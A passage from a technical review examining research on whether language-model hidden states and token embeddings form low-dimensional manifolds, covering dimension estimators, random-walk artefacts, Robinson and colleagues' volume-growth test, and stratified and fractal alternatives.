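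The two studies disagree about which layers carry the most meaning. Cheng and colleagues trained small classifiers on the states of each layer. The classifiers became worse at recovering sentence length around the start of the peak, and they detected swapped or out-of-place words best, or nearly best, within it. Valeriani and colleagues found that proteins of related structure, and images of the same class, were most often neighbours after the peak, where the estimated dimension was low. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the difference is partly due to method, since Valeriani and colleagues averaged over positions and judged meaning by neighbours, while they themselves used the last position and trained classifiers. Whatever the reason, a layer's dimension alone does not indicate how much meaning it holds.

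### What *Latent Semantic Manifolds* proves and what it measures

Mabrok estimated how many dimensions the hidden states of six smaller language models occupy on Wikipedia text, and built a theory around the results. The estimates rise to a peak in the middle layers and then fall. The paper calls this shape an hourglass, although an hourglass is narrowest in the middle.

| Model | Vector length | TwoNN peak | Levina–Bickel peak | Levina–Bickel, last layer |
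|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124M) | 768 | 19.2 | 23.1 | 11.2 |
| OPT-125M | 768 | 19.5 | 25.0 | 15.4 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 21.7 | 27.0 | 17.4 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 1,600 | 20.2 | 27.0 | 14.7 |
| OPT-1.3B | 2,048 | 20.9 | 29.1 | 14.2 |
| Pythia-1B | 2,048 | 22.1 | 29.8 | 14.1 |

The TwoNN peaks barely change, even though the longest vectors have nearly three times as many components as the shortest. The estimators broadly agree except at layer 0 (the embeddings), where Levina–Bickel gives inflated values. Mabrok takes this disagreement, along with the earlier finding against the embedding table, as a sign that the later layers create the manifold.

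The theory assumes this conclusion, because its central hypothesis is that all of a layer's possible states lie on a smooth manifold. Mabrok defines distance on the manifold by how easily one could tell two states apart from their next-token probabilities, so two states that lead to the same predictions count as close even if their components are very different. The paper proves two theorems about how a model converts a hidden state into a token, and both assume that the manifold hypothesis holds.

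One theorem concerns rounding error. If each state is replaced by the nearest token's vector, the mean squared distance *D* between them has a lower bound of the form

$$D \ge C\left(\frac{\mathrm{vol}(M)}{n}\right)^{2/k}$$

where *M* is the manifold, *k* its dimension, *n* the number of tokens in the vocabulary and *C* a factor that depends on *k* and on how the states are distributed. For *k* = 20, halving this bound takes 2<sup>10</sup>, or about a thousand, times as many tokens. The proof needs the token vectors to lie on the same manifold as the states, but the hypothesis only puts them on the manifold of the embedding layer. None of the experiments measures *D*, so this bound remains untested.

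The other theorem is about states whose two highest token scores are nearly tied. The gap between these scores is called the margin. States with a margin below a small threshold *ε* lie in a thin layer along the borders between token regions, and under the theorem, the volume of this layer grows in proportion to *ε*. This proportional growth follows from the theorem's assumptions, but the exact slope does not, because the assumptions only set a minimum for how steeply the margin rises away from a border.

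Mabrok tested this by measuring the share of token positions with a margin below each threshold. On logarithmic axes, the slopes of share against threshold were between 0.87 and 1.12, close to the predicted value of 1, so the share was roughly proportional to the threshold. In GPT-2, for example, 5% of positions had a margin below 0.041, 25% below 0.228 and half below 0.487.

But this result is not evidence for a manifold, because it would also hold if the states filled all 768 dimensions. Token regions would still have borders, and the layer along those borders would still thicken in proportion to *ε*. More generally, if a quantity's probability density is positive and roughly constant near zero, the share of cases below a small threshold grows in proportion to that threshold.

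Mabrok's evidence for smoothness comes from two rough measures of curvature. The first is the share of variance among each state's neighbours that lies off a flat plane fitted to them, which is only about one part in 100,000. The second is how much the fitted plane turns from one state to the next, which stays bounded. Both results are compatible with a smooth surface, but a flat plane of high enough dimension fits any small set of points. For example, a 19-dimensional plane can pass through any 20 points. Mabrok compares the curvature values across layers and models but not with those of a random cloud of points of the same size, so we can't tell from them whether the surface is unusually smooth.

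### How the sample and the scale change the answer

Mabrok acknowledges that real states would probably lie near a manifold rather than on it, and proposes checking whether the estimated dimension changes significantly with the size of the neighbourhood. If it does, the data do not lie on a single well-defined manifold.

Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026), in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, traced changes in measured dimension to the choice of words in the sample. In the model Qwen3-8B, hidden states at nouns seemed to have a much higher dimension than those at prepositions, but the sample contained more than 2,600 different nouns and only about 43 prepositions. When they used 25 words of each kind, with 400 examples per word, hidden states at prepositions had the higher dimension.

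The states of one word in many contexts tend to form a cloud, with the clouds of other words farther away. If the neighbourhood is smaller than the number of examples per word, nearly all the neighbours come from the same cloud, and the estimate describes how one word varies with context. A larger neighbourhood reaches other clouds, so the estimate describes how the words are arranged. The unmatched comparison therefore measured different things for nouns and prepositions. It had about four examples per noun and more than 200 per preposition on average, so a neighbourhood of 128 states usually spanned many nouns but could stay within a single preposition.

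To test this explanation, Osman and colleagues built 11 samples of 10,000 states each, with between one and 10,000 different nouns. They predicted that the change would begin when the neighbourhood size equalled the number of examples per noun, which is at about 78 nouns for a neighbourhood of 128 states. The prediction has no adjustable parameters, and it held for neighbourhoods of 16 to 512 states. As the number of nouns increased, the estimated dimension fell until the change began, then rose and levelled off. The same pattern appeared in other models.

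They also checked the clouds directly by looking at each state's nearest neighbours. In the early and middle layers, almost all of these neighbours came from the same word as the state. In the last layers of the most varied samples, the share fell to between 0.2 and 0.4, which is still far above chance.

By Mabrok's criterion, this counts against a single manifold of fixed dimension, at least for samples in which words recur. Separate clouds better describe the early and middle layers. Cheng and colleagues found a range of scales over which their estimates were nearly constant, but they sampled ordinary text, where word frequencies are very uneven. If "the" ends 5% of 10,000 excerpts, it has 500 states, and the 64 nearest neighbours of any one of them can all be other "the" states. But a word that ends only one excerpt has only other words as neighbours. A stable average could therefore mix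 estimates from within one word's states with estimates across different words.

Noise raises the estimated dimension, whereas too large a neighbourhood lowers it. A sheet of paper looks two-dimensional from a distance but is three-dimensional at scales smaller than its thickness. Small random variation in the hidden states likewise adds dimensions at short distances, and TwoNN is especially sensitive to it because it uses the shortest distances available. At large distances, curvature and changes in density distort the estimate. Cheng and colleagues therefore looked for a range of intermediate distances over which the estimate is stable.

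Small samples are a harder problem. In *d* dimensions, it takes on the order of 10<sup>*d*</sup> points for each to have a neighbour within a tenth of the data's width in every direction, or 10<sup>20</sup> points for 20 dimensions. Mabrok had about 1,800 per layer. With so few points, even the nearest neighbours are far away, and the neighbourhood extends past the edge of the data. The number of neighbours then grows too slowly with distance, so the estimated dimension is too low. Schulte and Rügamer found, using artificial data of known dimension, that this underestimate gets drastically worse as the true dimension rises.

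An estimate of 20 is therefore better read as a lower bound. The peaks in Mabrok's six models could be nearly identical partly because they were all estimated with the same sample size. Cheng and colleagues used samples of 10,000 and found that the peak grew with model size in the Pythia family, though much more between 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters than between 6.9 and 12 billion.

### Do the estimates follow any true dimension?

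Schulte and Rügamer also object to trusting the shape of the profile, which researchers often do even when they accept that the estimates are too low. Their argument uses Lipschitz maps, which never stretch a distance by more than some fixed factor. Such a map can bend, fold or flatten a sheet, but it can't turn the sheet into a solid block, because it can't raise the pointwise dimension. This dimension measures how fast the probability in a neighbourhood of a point falls as the neighbourhood shrinks to nothing, and it is what Levina–Bickel, TwoNN and GRIDE are all meant to estimate.

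A Lipschitz map cannot raise the dimension of its input. Most components of a neural network are Lipschitz, and so is standard attention as long as its inputs are bounded. The true dimension should therefore stay the same or fall from layer to layer, but almost every study finds that the estimated dimension rises in the early layers. Schulte and Rügamer reproduced this rise in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B with 10,000 Wikipedia prompts. They conclude that the estimates across layers do not follow the true dimension even approximately.

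For language models, they add a simpler argument. There are only countably many finite texts, so each layer can produce only countably many states, and a countable set of points has dimension zero. If so, any positive estimate of the dimension of a layer's states is wrong.

Both arguments depend on shrinking the neighbourhood to nothing, and a defender of the profiles can reply that this is the wrong limit. A photograph printed in tiny dots also has dimension zero in this limit, but at reading distance the dots cover a two-dimensional page. A Lipschitz map can also raise the apparent dimension at a fixed scale. A ribbon one metre long and one millimetre wide looks like a line when measured in centimetres. Stretching its width a thousandfold makes it look like a sheet, although its dimension was already two. A rising profile could reflect a real change of this kind.

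The theorem about layers also fits language models less well than image networks. It assumes that the representation at one layer determines the representation at the next. This holds for all the positions of a text together, but not for the last position alone, which Schulte and Rügamer measured, as did Cheng and colleagues. If the last token varies along one coordinate and an earlier token along another, attention can add information about the earlier token to the last position. The state there can then vary in two ways, so its dimension can rise from one to two without contradicting the theorem.

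If these replies are right, the profiles are still valid as descriptions at a chosen scale, but we can no longer claim that an estimate reveals the dimension of an underlying manifold. The replies also don't explain why the estimates rise and fall. Schulte and Rügamer examined the distances and found that, in the early layers, near and far neighbours moved away by similar amounts, so the ratios between their distances shrank towards 1. If two distances of 1.0 and 1.1 each grow by 4, their ratio *m* falls from 1.10 to 1.02, and 1/ln *m* rises from about 10 to about 50. The vectors do get longer from layer to layer, but uniform growth alone can't produce the peak, because multiplying all distances by the same factor leaves their ratios unchanged.

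The number of vector components can't explain the mid-depth peak in estimated dimension, because that number is the same in every layer. The average angle between states also hardly changed with depth. The best match was the entropy of the PCA variances, which is high when the variance is spread evenly over many straight directions and low when a few directions hold most of it. This entropy rose and fell with the estimated dimension in both language models and image networks. Schulte and Rügamer therefore propose that the dimension profiles reflect how widely the variance is spread, although the resemblance between the curves does not prove that one causes the other. If their reading is right, PCA could have shown the mid-depth peak, and the peak carries no information about curved surfaces.

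### Why a random walk looks low-dimensional

A plot of a single trajectory can also mislead, because even a path with no structure can look low-dimensional. In a space with many more dimensions than a walk has steps, random steps are almost perpendicular to each other, so a random walk of 1,000 steps spans about 1,000 dimensions. Yet its first three principal components hold about 83% of its variance.

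To see why, describe the walk as a sum of waves, where wave *k* completes *k* half-cycles between the start and the end. Random steps have no preferred rhythm, so on average they contain all the waves in equal strength. A position is the sum of all the steps so far, and summing weakens the fast waves, because they reverse before they can carry the walk very far. The size of wave *k* in the positions is proportional to 1/*k*, and its variance to 1/*k*². In a space of many dimensions, the waves point in nearly perpendicular directions, so each one becomes a principal component. Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, the share of component *k* is

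$$\frac{6}{\pi^2 k^2}$$

The first three principal components hold 61%, 15% and 7% of the variance, and the first ten hold 94%. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein derived this result in a 2018 paper on the paths neural networks take during training.

A long random walk also produces orderly plots. Its first component traces half a cosine wave and its second a full one, so plotting one against the other gives a smooth parabola. Mabrok found that the final-layer states of all six models fall along a parabolic arc, and took this as a sign of a one-dimensional backbone. Mabrok's plots used a different method and combined states from many passages, so a random walk may not explain the arc. But the arc is weak evidence for a backbone, because a random walk without one can produce the same shape.

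Estimators based on neighbour distances don't solve the problem. In a random walk, the typical distance between two positions grows with the square root of the number of steps separating them, so the number of positions within a distance *r* grows as *r*². The Levina–Bickel estimator, with a fairly large neighbourhood, would therefore give a dimension of about 2. TwoNN would give a much higher number for the same walk. The two nearest neighbours of most positions are the ones just before and just after, both about one step away, so the ratio of their distances is close to 1, which produces a high estimate.

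Neither number is the dimension of a smooth surface. A smooth surface looks flatter the closer one looks, but a random walk does not, because its successive moves are unrelated at every scale down to the single step. A low estimate therefore cannot establish smoothness. It measures how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance, but does not measure whether those neighbours lie close to a common plane.

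The random walk does not explain all the low estimates. Cheng and colleagues took one state from each of thousands of separate excerpts, so consecutive positions on a single path could not have produced their results. The contrast between ordinary and shuffled text also shows that the estimates depend on something the models have learned. These results support the claim that hidden states, at the scales measured, are far from filling the available space. Separate clouds, crossing sheets and tangled paths can all have that property. Distinguishing between these shapes requires the evidence of constant dimension and gentle bending described earlier, compared with a random cloud of the same size and variances.

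## Do learned embeddings form a manifold?

Low dimension doesn't establish that the embeddings form a manifold. To check, we need a test that manifolds pass and at least some other shapes fail. Robinson and colleagues devised one and applied it to the token embeddings of GPT-2, Llemma-7B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B. All four embedding tables failed, but the meaning of that result depends on how the test works.

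### Counting tokens in a growing ball

In the test, Robinson and colleagues measure the distance from a single token to every other token in the vocabulary and count how many lie within a radius *r*. If the tokens were spread evenly in three dimensions, for example, doubling *r* would multiply the count by 8. On a plot of the logarithm of the count against the logarithm of the radius, the points would form a straight line whose slope is the dimension (log 8 / log 2 = 3).

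TwoNN and related estimators rely on the same fact, but their estimates are usually averaged over many points. Here every token gets its own curve, so we can see whether the dimension differs between tokens and whether it changes as the ball around one token grows. For the token "#" in GPT-2, the slope is about 53. The poster by Robinson and colleagues plots this curve for radii from roughly 3.6 to 4.0. At that slope, this 11% increase in radius multiplies the number of tokens in the ball by more than 250.

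A manifold looks flat near every point, so the slope should stay constant while the ball is small. Robinson and colleagues therefore reject the manifold hypothesis near a token if the slope changes significantly, with a p-value below 0.001. The p-value is the probability of seeing a change at least that large if the hypothesis were true.

The reach determines how small the ball must be. In a Swiss roll whose neighbouring turns are a distance *g* apart, a ball with a radius below *g* contains only a patch of its own turn, and the slope is 2. Between *r* = *g* and *r* = 1.5*g*, the ball also cuts into the turns on either side, and the number of points in it grows by a factor of about 4.75. That corresponds to a dimension of 3.8, although the sheet is two-dimensional. The roll's reach is at most *g*/2, so a ball smaller than the reach can't touch the next turn. Only slope changes at radii below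 the reach are therefore evidence against a manifold.

### Why a fibre bundle can lose dimensions but not gain them

A manifold could fail this test just because it is narrow in one direction. Suppose a long strip of paper is one centimetre wide. Around a point on its midline, a ball with a radius under half a centimetre contains a full disc of paper, and the slope is 2. A ball with a radius of 5 centimetres extends past both edges and contains about 10 square centimetres of paper. Doubling that radius only doubles the area, so the slope has fallen to 1, even though the strip has no irregularities.

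To allow for such cases, Robinson and colleagues also test a weaker hypothesis, that the tokens come from a fibre bundle. In the strip, the long direction is the base and each short crosswise line is a fibre. More generally, every point of the whole space *T* belongs to a fibre over one point of a lower-dimensional base *S*, and the fibres all have the same shape. One can think of the base as signal and the fibres as noise, provided that the noise has the same number of dimensions everywhere. Up to constant factors, their theorem gives the number of tokens within radius *r* as

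$$N(r) \sim \begin{cases} r^{\dim T} & \text{if } r \le \rho \\ N(\rho) + (r-\rho)^{\dim S} & \text{if } r > \rho \end{cases}$$

where *ρ* is the radius at which the ball first sticks out of the space. Since *S* has fewer dimensions than *T*, the slope should fall as the ball grows.

The slope can increase on a different kind of shape, such as a sheet with a thread attached to its edge. A small ball around a point on the thread contains only thread, so the slope is 1. Once the ball is large enough to reach the sheet, the number of points inside it grows faster and the slope rises. No fibre bundle has this property, because its fibres would have to change dimension from place to place. We can therefore reject both the manifold and fibre-bundle hypotheses if the slope rises, but only the manifold hypothesis if it falls.

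Robinson and colleagues illustrate the rule with three GPT-2 tokens. The curve for "#" has no significant bend. The curve for "¢" bends once, near a radius of 3.9, in the direction a fibre bundle allows. The curve for "$" bends near 3.8 in the allowed direction and near 4.0 in the forbidden one. None of the three tokens meets the 0.001 threshold they use for their results.

### The results for four models

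The full test checks for one slope change at smaller radii and another at larger radii. The dimensions below are quartiles over all tokens, so half of each model's tokens have dimensions between the outer two numbers.

| Model | Tokens | Manifold rejected | Fibre bundle rejected (smaller / larger radii) | Dimension, smaller radii | Dimension, larger radii |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 12 / 7 | 20, 389, 531 | 8, 14, 32 |
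| Llemma-7B | 32,016 | 33 | 0 / 1 | 4,096, 4,096, 4,096 | 8, 11, 14 |
| Mistral-7B | 32,016 | 40 | 1 / 2 | 9, 48, 220 | 5, 6, 9 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0 / 0 | 2, 108, 235 | 2, 5, 145 |

The smallest p-values for the manifold test lie between about 5 × 10⁻⁹ and 3 × 10⁻⁷. The evidence against fibre bundles is much weaker outside GPT-2. Llemma has only one rejection of a fibre bundle, with a p-value of about 3 × 10⁻⁴, and Pythia has none. *A Type Theory of Sense* (2026), a paper on meaning as movement through a learned space, obscures this difference by reporting *p* < 3 × 10⁻⁷ for both hypotheses.

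Llemma's dimension of 4,096 equals the number of components in its vectors, and a table of 32,016 tokens is too small to establish that many dimensions. At a slope of 4,096, the number of tokens within the radius grows a hundredfold when the radius grows by 0.11%, so many tokens must lie at almost exactly the same distance. At larger radii, where the median slope is 11, the same growth takes a 52% increase in radius. The smaller-radius figures therefore partly measure how hard it is to tell near tokens from far ones.

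### How one token in a thousand can matter

Between 99.8% and 99.9% of tokens passed the manifold test, but that doesn't establish that the embeddings form a manifold, because a manifold must look flat near every one of its points. The surface of a cone is smooth everywhere except at the tip, and that one point stops it from being a smooth manifold. Passing the test is also weak evidence because, as Robinson and colleagues stress, a token without a significant slope change may still lie in an irregular neighbourhood that the test failed to detect.

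Rare exceptions could also matter in practice. If irregular tokens appeared in text as often as they do in GPT-2's vocabulary, about three-quarters of 1,000-token passages would contain at least one.

A more serious problem is that the threshold is also one in a thousand. If every token satisfied the manifold hypothesis, and nobody corrected for the number of tests, chance alone would produce about 50 rejections each in GPT-2 and Pythia and 32 each in Llemma and Mistral. The actual numbers are 68, 54, 33 and 40, so only GPT-2 has clearly more rejections than chance would produce.

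Robinson and colleagues state that their p-values account for multiple testing. If the correction covers the whole vocabulary, nearly all the rejections are genuine, and it is a coincidence that their number is close to the chance level in three models. If it covers only the repeated tests at a single token, most of the rejections could be false alarms. A common safeguard is to use 0.05 divided by the number of tokens as the threshold. Applying this to their lists leaves seven tokens: "Xan" and "chemist" in GPT-2, "clojure", "agu" and a Cyrillic token in Llemma, "CV" in Mistral, and "psychotic" in Pythia.

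Every model keeps at least one, which is enough for the global claim. But the claim then depends on a few extremely small p-values being accurate. These are hard to compute accurately because the points on a counting curve are not independent, since every token within a radius of 3.8 is also within 3.9. A test that ignored this would produce p-values that are too small.

The uncertainty also affects what we can learn from the lists of irregular tokens. Robinson and colleagues report that Llemma and Mistral have identical vocabularies but almost entirely different irregular tokens, and they conclude that each model's training leaves a distinctive mark on its embedding table. But the two lists would differ just as much if they contained only false positives. They also describe GPT-2's irregular tokens as ones that can only begin a word, but by their own labels this is true of 45 out of 68,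 and a large share of GPT-2's whole vocabulary can only begin a word.

Their other argument against a manifold, which doesn't depend on the rejections, is that the estimated dimension varies enormously between tokens, whereas a manifold has the same dimension everywhere. In GPT-2, the distribution of estimates has at least three peaks, which the poster by Robinson and colleagues associates with different kinds of token. One group contains numbers, months, days of the week and compass directions, another contains single English words, and a third contains mostly word fragments. Random error would be unlikely to sort the vocabulary this way.

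But the groups may differ for reasons other than dimension. For example, many word fragments rarely appear in training text, so their embeddings get few updates and may stay close to their random starting values. Nearly random vectors would look high-dimensional whatever the shape of the rest of the embedding table.

### What a rejection can mean

Some smooth manifold passes through any finite set of points if it can bend sharply enough, so no test of a finite vocabulary can rule out every manifold. Robinson and colleagues rule out manifolds whose reach exceeds the radii they tested. A rejection means either that the underlying space has a singularity, a point where it is not smooth, or that it is a manifold with a smaller reach, so it bends more sharply or nearly touches itself.

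The distinction depends on how they chose the radii. They acknowledge that reach is difficult to estimate from data, and set the maximum radius by inspecting plots of count against radius for a random sample of tokens. This is somewhat circular, since a bend in such a plot could mean either that the ball's radius exceeds the reach or that there is a singularity. Setting the maximum on one set of tokens and testing another would not remove the ambiguity, because reach is a property of the whole space and a single tight fold anywhere can make it small.

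For many purposes, it hardly matters whether the embeddings form a very contorted manifold or a singular space. Interpolating between two tokens, or measuring the distance between them along the surface, is unreliable on either. The distinction does matter for the claim in the paper's title, and for any argument that carries singularities from the embedding table into later layers.

Uneven density is another explanation. For example, tokens could lie along a straight line, one per centimetre, except for a crowded stretch with 100 per centimetre that begins 10 centimetres to the right of our starting point. Within a radius of 10 centimetres, the count is about 20 and the slope is 1. Within 12 centimetres, the count is about 222, so the slope between the two radii is about 13. The rule above would reject both the manifold and the fibre bundle, even though the tokens lie on a straight line.

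The theorem doesn't exclude such cases, since it allows any smooth density, but its growth rates hold only for balls small enough that the density hardly varies inside them. A finite vocabulary may have no tokens that close together. In GPT-2, the plotted curves begin at a radius of about 3.6, so they don't show the space at much smaller distances. Word embeddings are also likely to have uneven density, since a language has many more names and common nouns than prepositions. One could estimate how much the unevenness matters by scattering artificial tokens over a known smooth surface with similarly uneven density and counting the rejections.

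Robinson and colleagues also plot the region around the token "ember" in Mistral, reduced from 4,096 dimensions to three. In the plot, "ember" and "P" seem to sit at cusps (sharp, exposed points), while ":" and "ly" seem to sit at pinch points, where the shape narrows between wider parts. Only "ember" of these four tokens is on the list of 40 rejections. Reducing the dimensions can create such features by itself, just as the shadow of a coiled wire can cross itself when the wire does not.

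### From the embedding table to the rest of the model

All these tests concern token embeddings before context changes them. But a theory of generation is about hidden states, and attention and feed-forward layers might smooth out any irregularity in the embeddings. Robinson and colleagues offer two mathematical results to show that these layers often don't.

One result shows that if the space *T* of single tokens is not a manifold, lengthening the context can't remove the singularities for good. The space of sequences of length *w* is *T*<sup>*w*</sup>, in which each token contributes its own embedding. The proof uses the lemma that if *X* and *X* × *Y* are both manifolds, then *Y* must be one too. Take *X* to be *T*<sup>*w*−1</sup> and *Y* to be *T*. Since *T* is not a manifold, *T*<sup>*w*</sup> can't be one whenever *T*<sup>*w*−1</sup> is. At best, every other sequence length could give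 a manifold.

The lemma is false as stated. In the 1950s, the topologist R. H. Bing constructed the "dogbone space" by collapsing certain arcs in three-dimensional space to points. This space, *Y*, is not a manifold, but its product with a line, *X*, is ordinary four-dimensional space. The published proof goes wrong by treating the projection from *X* × *Y* to *Y* as a smooth map between manifolds, which already assumes that *Y* is one.

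For smooth manifolds, however, a different proof gives the stronger conclusion that if *T* is not a smooth manifold, then *T*<sup>*w*</sup> is not one for any sequence length *w*. Suppose *T*<sup>*w*</sup> is a smooth manifold. The map that keeps the first token of a sequence and replaces all the others with fixed ones is smooth, and applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once. By a standard theorem, the set of outputs of such a map is a smooth manifold. This set is a copy of *T*, since only the first token varies, so *T* must be a smooth manifold too. The hypothesis is about smooth manifolds, because reach and curvature make little sense for a space as wild as Bing's.

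The repaired lemma still doesn't apply to the hidden states. A point of *T*<sup>*w*</sup> is a list of embeddings before the model has processed them, and a model could in principle map a singular space of inputs onto a smooth space of hidden states. For example, squashing a figure 8 onto a line removes the crossing, but it also moves some different points to the same position.

The other result is meant to exclude this. Suppose that *T* lies inside a smooth manifold of dimension *d*, that the model's vectors have *ℓ* components, and that we collect *m* output tokens from a model with a context window of *w* tokens. The theorem requires

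$$m > \frac{2wd}{\ell} \qquad \text{and} \qquad m \le w$$

Under these conditions, a "generic" transformer carries *T*<sup>*w*</sup> into its output without tearing it or gluing different points together, so crossings and pinches survive.

The first condition is based on the fact that an object of dimension *n* can fit without crossing itself in a space with more than 2*n* dimensions. For example, a curve's shadow on a flat wall usually crosses itself, but in three or more dimensions a small adjustment to the curve removes any crossing. A sequence of *w* tokens varies along at most *wd* dimensions, and *m* outputs with *ℓ* components each provide *mℓ* numbers, so we need *mℓ* > 2*wd*. Both conditions can hold only if *d* is less than half of *ℓ*.

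Robinson and colleagues substitute the median dimension for *d*. With the estimates from smaller radii, Mistral and Pythia satisfy the conditions, needing 97 and 217 output tokens, respectively, from windows of 4,096. Llemma fails by a wide margin. GPT-2 narrowly fails because its median of 389 is just above half of 768, so it would need 1,038 output tokens from a window of 1,024. With the estimates from larger radii, all four models satisfy the conditions.

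The median is the wrong quantity because a manifold that contains all of *T* must have at least as many dimensions as the most complicated part of *T*. Mistral and Pythia may well pass anyway, since their upper quartiles of 220 and 235 are still far below half of 4,096. GPT-2, with an upper quartile of 531, clearly fails. The larger-radius estimates are even less suitable. At large radii the paper strip looks one-dimensional, but no smooth curve contains it.

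Even when its conditions hold, the theorem covers only "generic" transformers. Exceptions are negligible among all the transformers of the kind considered, but training selects particular ones, which could be exceptions. It also applies only to the continuous vectors behind the *m* output tokens, because a list of discrete tokens can't contain a copy of a continuous space. The theorem preserves topology, but a curve with a cusp can be straightened without tearing or gluing, so a transformer that satisfies the theorem could still smooth out a cusp or a tight bend. The volume test doesn't distinguish these from true crossings, which the theorem does preserve.

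On their poster, Robinson and colleagues list several practical implications: small changes to a prompt that contains an irregular token may greatly change the response, neither longer contexts nor fine-tuning will fix this, and it may explain "glitch tokens", which make a model behave erratically. The theorem doesn't establish the claim about fine-tuning if fine-tuning changes the embeddings, since *T* is then a different space. A singularity also doesn't make a response unstable by itself, because a transformer's calculations are continuous until it picks a token, and a continuous function can change gradually near a singularity.

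Robinson and colleagues leave the question of whether irregular tokens destabilise responses to future experiments. One could write pairs of prompts with the same meaning, one containing an irregular token and the other a regular token, and compare how much the responses vary. The two tokens would need to be equally common, because a model may handle rare tokens badly whatever the geometry around them.

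### Would hidden states pass the same test?

Hidden states suit volume-growth tests better than token embeddings in one respect, because researchers can run more text through the model to get more points at small distances. But the evidence so far suggests that hidden states may still fail these tests. Osman and colleagues found that, in the early and middle layers, the states of each word form a separate cloud. As a ball centred on one state expanded, the number of states inside it would rise until the ball contained the whole cloud, stay nearly level across the gap, and rise again when the ball reached the next cloud. Under the rule for slopes, this second rise would be grounds to reject even a fibre bundle.

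The ball should not extend that far if its radius is limited to the reach, which is at most half the gap between clouds. With that limit, each cloud might count as a small manifold. But a manifold made of thousands of separate pieces is of little use to a theory of trajectories, because a path from one word's cloud to the next word's would have to leave the manifold at every token.

*A Type Theory of Sense* cites other probes of contextual embeddings that found large variation in local dimension. This would count against a single manifold if the variation reflects more than sample size and scale. Mabrok, however, reports low curvature, which would fit a smooth manifold but has not been compared with the curvature of a random cloud of points.

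Two papers from 2026 accept the result about token embeddings and draw modest conclusions from it. *Manifold Bandits*, which describes a way to choose training problems for language models, drops the assumption of a single smooth manifold. Its method repeatedly divides the states in an intermediate layer into smaller, locally coherent regions and uses these to choose the problems, which requires only that nearby states belong to similar problems. *A Type Theory of Sense* points out that a smooth manifold contains endless paths, so smoothness would not determine how a text continues, and that a failure of smoothness does not by itself rule out any particular continuation. This weakens Robinson and colleagues' inference that dynamical theories of language models may not apply, since a law of motion may not need a manifold.

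### Singularities at words with several meanings

Jakubowski, Gašić and Zibrowius (2020), in *Topology of Word Embeddings*, proposed that word embeddings form a "pinched manifold" rather than a true manifold. A pinched manifold is a smooth space in which some separate points have been glued together. A word such as "bank" belongs near both "river" and "loan", but it has only one vector, so the two regions must meet there. The researchers devised a topological measure of how irregular the space is around a word's vector and found that it correlates with the word's number of meanings.

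Robinson and colleagues see support for this idea in the tokens for which their test rejects the fibre-bundle hypothesis. "Affect" and "monitor" can each be a noun or a verb. The fragment "aunder" needs one more letter to become "launder", which can apply to clothes or money. "Wins" can be a noun, a verb or the start of "winsome". But the same list of 23 tokens includes "Malaysian", "Palestinian", "Thankfully" and "laughable", which have no comparable range of meanings. Many English words can be both nouns and verbs, and almost any fragment can be extended into several words. The list would support the idea only if ambiguous tokens were more common in it than among tokens of similar frequency that passed the test.

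The geometry also raises a difficulty. Suppose the two meanings are two flat sheets in four-dimensional space that touch at a single point. A ball of radius *r* around that point contains two discs with a total area of 2π*r*². Doubling the radius still quadruples the area, so the slope is 2, exactly as on one sheet, and the test detects nothing. Now start from a point on one sheet at a distance *s* from the contact. With the sheets at right angles, the area within *r* is

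$$A(r) = \begin{cases} \pi r^2 & \text{if } r \le s \\ \pi r^2 + \pi(r^2 - s^2) & \text{if } r > s \end{cases}$$

The slope jumps from 2 to 4 at *r* = *s* and then falls back towards 2. So in this simple case the test would flag the neighbours of an ambiguous word but pass the word itself. This may be why "ly", the poster's example of a token with several meanings, isn't among the tokens the test rejects for Mistral. If the two meanings occupied regions of different dimensions, like the thread and the sheet, the test could detect the junction directly.

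The pinched-manifold theory explains irregularities in the embedding table but doesn't predict that they persist in the hidden states of later layers. Hidden states depend on context, so the two regions around "bank" no longer have to meet, and the space may be smoother.

### Pieces of different dimensions

A stratified space consists of manifolds of different dimensions joined in an orderly way. Examples include a sheet with a thread attached and two crossing lines, where the crossing point is a zero-dimensional piece. Robinson, Dey and Sweet (2024) described embedding tables this way in an earlier study, *The structure of the token space for large language models*. In most of the models they examined, some tokens had neighbourhoods of dimension zero, which would make those tokens isolated from the rest. *Exploring the Stratified Space Structure of an RL Game* (2025) applies the volume-growth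 method to a game played by a reinforcement-learning system, which learns by trial and error.

A stratified space, whose pieces can have different dimensions, fits the grouped dimensions in GPT-2 better than a single manifold does, but it is also a much easier hypothesis to satisfy. Joining pieces of suitable dimensions can make the slope rise or fall at almost any radius, and any finite set of points is a stratified space made of separate dots. The hypothesis is testable only if it limits the number of pieces and how sharply they bend, just as the manifold hypothesis needed limits. A stronger test would fit the pieces to some of the data and check whether they predict the local dimension of the rest.

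In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) assume that a model's vector is a sum of features, such as a colour or a date, only some of which are present at a time. They argue that a feature with a continuous range of values can trace out a manifold of its own. For the time of year, this would be a loop, because late December is close to early January. In their theory, the angle between two vectors can reflect the length of the shortest path along the feature's manifold between the corresponding values. They tested the theory's assumptions and predictions on text embeddings and hidden states.

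If each vector combines several such features, the whole set need not be a manifold. A sentence that mentions only a date could vary along one loop, while one that mentions a date and a temperature could vary in two independent ways. The local dimension would then depend on what the text is about, making the set a stratified space. Dimension estimates in the tens could reflect a few tens of features present together. During generation, the state would move along several small manifolds at once, and features would appear and disappear as the text changed subject. Evidence that dates form a smooth loop therefore doesn't show that the whole set is a single manifold.

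### When the correct shape is a fractal

All these proposals infer a shape from data whose true geometry nobody knows. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, avoided this problem by generating the training data themselves. One of their sources has three internal states and emits one of three symbols at each step. An observer who sees only the symbols can't be sure which state the source is in, but can assign a probability to each. These probabilities add up to 1, so every possible belief corresponds to a point in a triangle.

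Each new symbol changes the observer's belief according to Bayes' rule, which moves the point. Each of the three symbols maps the whole triangle to a smaller, distorted triangle inside it. After two symbols there are nine smaller triangles, and after three there are 27. The beliefs that an ideal observer could reach after long sequences form a fractal, with detail at every scale.

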